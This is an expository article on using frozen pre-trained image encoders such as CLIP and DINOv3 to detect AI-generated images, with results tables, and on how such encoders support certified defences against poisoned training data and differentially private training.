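Frozen encoders have done much better on images than on encrypted traffic, where simple classifiers using header fields often beat them. Some classifiers built on a frozen encoder such as CLIP's detect AI-generated images. Others classify ordinary images, with a guarantee that they will withstand tampering or protect private training data.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

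Many early AI image generators were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Later generators were often diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Detectors trained on GAN images mostly failed on diffusion images.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) investigated why in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. The standard detector was a ResNet-50 whose developers had started from ImageNet weights and then trained the whole network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from one GAN, ProGAN. In their test with images from a diffusion model, Ojha and colleagues found that it correctly classified 99.6% of real photographs but only 3% of the fakes.

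GANs often leave a regular pattern in the fine detail of an image, and diffusion models don't leave the same one. Ojha and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned to check for the GAN pattern and call everything else real, a shortcut that works well on the training data.

Their remedy was to use features that nobody had trained for this task. They froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of the same ProGAN data. These are the accuracies, averaged over real and generated images:

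| Test images from | ResNet-50, all weights trained | CLIP, all weights trained | CLIP, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, used in training | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| StyleGAN | 69.2 | 60.6 | 82.0 |
| GauGAN | 79.3 | 66.8 | 99.5 |
| Latent diffusion | 51.3 | 50.7 | 94.2 |
| Guided diffusion | 51.9 | 50.7 | 70.0 |
| Glide, a diffusion model | 54.4 | 52.2 | 79.1 |
| DALL-E mini, which generates an image token by token | 52.3 | 53.2 | 86.8 |
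| Average of 19 test sets | 64.7 | 60.6 | 81.4 |

The last two columns use the same kind of encoder, so the gain comes from freezing it. Training all the weights let the network learn the ProGAN pattern, much as ordinary fine-tuning reduced CLIP's robustness on ImageNet. Freezing did not always help. On two older generators, CRN and IMLE, the ResNet-50 scored 87.6% and 94.1%, while frozen CLIP scored 59.5% and 72.0%.

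Encoders pre-trained on ImageNet labels did worse than CLIP's. Ojha and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's more varied training images and more informative captions.

### How few examples are enough

In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023), Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues needed far fewer training images. They took captioned photographs, had a diffusion model generate an image from each caption, and trained a linear classifier on the CLIP features of both sets. Because each photograph had a generated partner with the same subject, the classifier could not use the subject to tell real images from generated ones.

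They tested it on 18 generators and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image. A detector that guesses scores 50 out of 100. In the last column, they had cropped, resized and compressed the test images to imitate sharing on social networks:

| Detector | Training images | AUC, original images | AUC, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
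| Ojha and colleagues | 720,000 | 84.1 | 71.8 |
| 1,000 pairs | 2,000 | 88.4 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 pairs, some resized or compressed | 2,000 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| 10,000 pairs, some resized or compressed | 20,000 | 90.0 | 85.2 |

Even ten pairs gave good results on unaltered images. On altered images, ten were too few, but 100 did almost as well as 10,000.

The choice of training images explains most of the lead that Cozzolino and colleagues' detector has over the earlier one. When they trained it on 10,000 images from ProGAN and 10,000 from the photograph collection that Ojha and colleagues had used, its AUC averaged 81.7 over three families of generator, compared with 84.0 for the earlier detector. The photographs in that collection show only a few kinds of scene, are all the same size, and mostly have the same compression quality, so a classifier can use these features as shortcuts.

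A high AUC also does not guarantee correct decisions. Suppose a new generator's fakes score 0.3 and 0.4, and real photographs score 0.1 and 0.2. The ranking is perfect, but a detector that flags everything above 0.5 misses every fake. On commercial generators, the version trained on 10,000 unaltered pairs had an AUC of 80.5 but an accuracy of 52.6%. Adding resized and compressed training images raised the AUC to 87.0 and the accuracy to 67.3%.

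### How well detectors work now

The best frozen-encoder detectors now correctly classify about 85% to 95% of images from generators they did not train on, but they still miss many fakes that have been shared through a social app.

CLIP's original encoder is no longer good enough for detecting AI-generated images. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector and ten others, then tested them on 25 sets of images. The CLIP-based detector was 72.5% accurate. Strong JPEG compression cut the share of fakes it caught from 71.5% to 33.0%. The other detectors caught between 0% and 17% of compressed fakes.

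Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the method with newer encoders, training each linear classifier on images from one 2022 diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The web images below come from social media and online forums. The nine recent generators include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana:

| Detector | Accuracy, web images | Accuracy, nine recent generators | Fakes caught, original files | Fakes caught, after a social app |
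|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as in Ojha and colleagues | 61.7 | 53.1 | not given | not given |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 70.4 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 84.2 | 90.7 | 93.9 | 71.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 | 68.5 |
| DINOv3 | 94.0 | 86.4 | 93.0 | 71.2 |
| DDA, a specialised detector | 85.0 | 69.5 | 89.5 | 53.2 |

Perception Encoder is another model trained on images and text. Meta's DINOv3 is trained on images alone, so it is self-supervised even by the narrow definition that excludes CLIP.

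The photographs used in training largely determine how many false alarms a detector raises. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on top of Perception Encoder with different datasets, then tested each one on modern photographs and images from 28 recent generators. The classifier trained on 50,000 images from an existing dataset caught 94.9% of fakes but recognised only 29.7% of real photographs. The one trained on 10,000 images the researchers chose for variety caught 94.4% of fakes and recognised 98.3% of real photographs. The 98.3% figure may be somewhat too high, since some of the training and test photographs came from the same websites.

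Even that detector would raise many false alarms where fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake, it would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 168 of the 9,900 real ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Tests now put more weight on altered images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a competition that used 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration. *REALIS* (2026) reports that distorting its images lowered the average AUC from 87 to 65 for detectors trained on its data, and from 72 to 54 for ready-made ones. These averages cover many kinds of detector, not just frozen encoders.

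Results on older benchmarks look much better. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark from Ojha and colleagues for a detector trained only on ProGAN images. But that benchmark's generators are old, so a high score is weak evidence that the detector works on images from current ones.

### What newer encoders detect

Zhou and colleagues think newer encoders do better because their pre-training data contained many AI-generated images. They compared the embeddings of generated images with those of short texts. In three of four collections, the original CLIP's closest match was a description of the content, such as "portrait". MetaCLIP 2's closest match was "AI generated" in three collections and the name of the generator Midjourney in the fourth.

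Zhou and colleagues also tested a DINOv3 model pre-trained only on satellite pictures. It caught 12.1% of the fakes in one web collection, compared with 89.5% for the version pre-trained on web images. However, the satellite data lack ordinary photographs as well as generated images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generated images. SigLIP 2's results are also hard to explain by exposure to generated images. Zhou and colleagues date its data to 2022, before the surge in AI images. It did not match fakes with the phrase "AI generated", yet it was 82.2% accurate on web images.

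Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, looked for the features that distinguish fake images from real ones. They partly turned real photographs into noise and had a diffusion model restore them. The copies showed the same scene, but a DINOv3 detector scored them as more likely to be fake. By swapping parts of the signal between originals and copies, they found that the detector relied mainly on coarse and medium-scale variations in the image. Compression and resizing mostly remove the finest detail, which helps explain why moderate amounts of either did little harm to detection.

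Their detector also had an AUC of 100 on two generators released after DINOv3, so it cannot have depended on pre-training images from those generators. The two explanations are compatible, since an encoder could learn traces from older generators that newer ones still leave. To settle the matter, someone would have to pre-train the same encoder with and without generated images.

Image encoders may not need to be trained on captions to detect generated images well, but their size seems to matter. Lee and colleagues found that encoders trained with text separated real from generated images more clearly than the DINO models did. In the 2026 tests by Cozzolino and colleagues, a mid-sized DINOv3 also did worse than MetaCLIP 2, with an average AUC of 94.1 against 96.9. Only the version with 7 billion parameters did better, at 98.8.

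Text can still improve a detector. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) initialized their linear classifier with embeddings of texts describing real and AI-generated images. This raised Perception Encoder's accuracy on nine sets of web images from 84.8% to 92.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether the encoder should stay frozen. When Zhou and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, DINOv3's accuracy on one web collection fell from 91.4% to 80.3% or lower. Cozzolino and colleagues found that LoRA raised DINOv3's average AUC from 98.8 to 99.5. The results may conflict partly because AUC measures how well images are ranked, while accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. LoRA could improve the ranking but shift the scores relative to that threshold. *Generalizable AI-Generated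 Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) also describes the question as unsettled.

### A guarantee against tampered training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters training examples to make a classifier fail. Some learning methods guarantee that a prediction will not change if the attacker alters no more than a certain number of examples, but they usually lose a lot of accuracy. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, tested whether CLIP's encoder reduces this loss.

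The simplest such method is a vote among nearest neighbours. To label an image, a program finds the K most similar training images and picks their most common label. Suppose K is 1,000, and 700 neighbours say "cat" and 300 say "dog". One altered example can at most take a vote from "cat" and give it to "dog", which cuts the lead by two. After 199 alterations, "cat" still wins by 501 to 499, whatever the attacker did. In general, ignoring the rule for breaking ties:

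guaranteed number = (votes for first − votes for second)/2, rounded up, minus 1

Better embeddings increase the lead because more of the neighbours agree. Bagging, another method with a guarantee, trains 1,000 classifiers on small random samples of the data and chooses the label that most of them predict. An altered example affects only the classifiers whose samples contain it.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes with 5,000 labelled training images:

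| Method | Features or network | Accuracy | Altered examples tolerated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Raw pixels | 19.4% | 36.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | Hand-designed features | 23.0% | 14.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | CLIP, frozen | 96.3% | 138.7 |
| Bagging | Linear classifier on pixels | 35.2% | 3.7 |
| Bagging | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| Bagging | CLIP, frozen | 97.9% | 70.3 |

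(The last column covers only images that the method labels correctly.)

Compared with ordinary training, bagging lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 19.6 points but frozen CLIP's by only 0.6. Each classifier in the vote learns from at most 1,000 examples, so an encoder that needs few labels has a large advantage. On a harder dataset with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, CLIP raised bagging's accuracy from 7.2% to 62.9%, though the guarantee covered an average of only 19.5 altered examples.

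### Privacy and small changes to an image

A classifier can reveal information about the examples it learned from. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that no single example make much difference to the result of training:

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same limit applies when the two sides are swapped. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.00001, so one example can raise the probability of any result to at most 2.72 times its original value, plus 0.00001.

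To meet this limit, the training program adds random noise to every update of the weights, and the noise lowers accuracy more when there are more weights to train. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings has only about 10,000 weights for ten classes. It reached 95.6% accuracy on STL10 with this guarantee, compared with 14.2% for the ResNet-18 and 23.7% for a linear classifier on pixels.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder can work better than freezing it. Another method protects against small, deliberate changes to an image by adding noise to many copies of it and choosing the most common label among them. With this method, frozen CLIP was 39.0% accurate, while fine-tuning the whole encoder on noisy images raised accuracy to 61.2%. That was about the same as the ResNet-18's 61.0%, and the guaranteed protection covered changes more than twice as large on average.

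Both datasets cover subjects that are common in CLIP's 400 million training pairs. A company sorting unusual images, such as scans of machine parts, might gain much less.

### The risk of sharing one encoder

The guarantees against poisoning cover only the labelled examples, and Liu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder. An attacker who altered the pre-training data could affect every classifier that uses the encoder, without touching any labelled examples. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, treat pre-training, fine-tuning and use as separate stages at which an attack can happen.

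Unintentional errors spread in the same way. Suppose ten websites each use a detector that misses 10% of fakes. If the detectors' errors were independent, only one fake in 10 billion would get past all ten, but if their errors were identical, one in ten would. Websites that train their own classifiers on one shared encoder fall between these two cases, because their classifiers differ but use the same embeddings.

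Switching to another encoder may not help if both have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues built detectors on four newer encoders. When AI had changed only part of an image, these detectors caught 45% to 62% of the fakes. The researchers suspect that the untouched parts obscure the edit when the whole image is summarised in one embedding. A specialised detector called Effort caught 77% to 80% of these partly edited images.

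Combining different kinds of detector offers some protection. In a 2023 study, Cozzolino and colleagues found that their CLIP detector's scores were almost unrelated to those of a detector that relies on fine detail. They accepted an image as real only if both detectors did, which raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 80.5%. On resized and compressed images, where much of the fine detail is gone, accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 72.7%.
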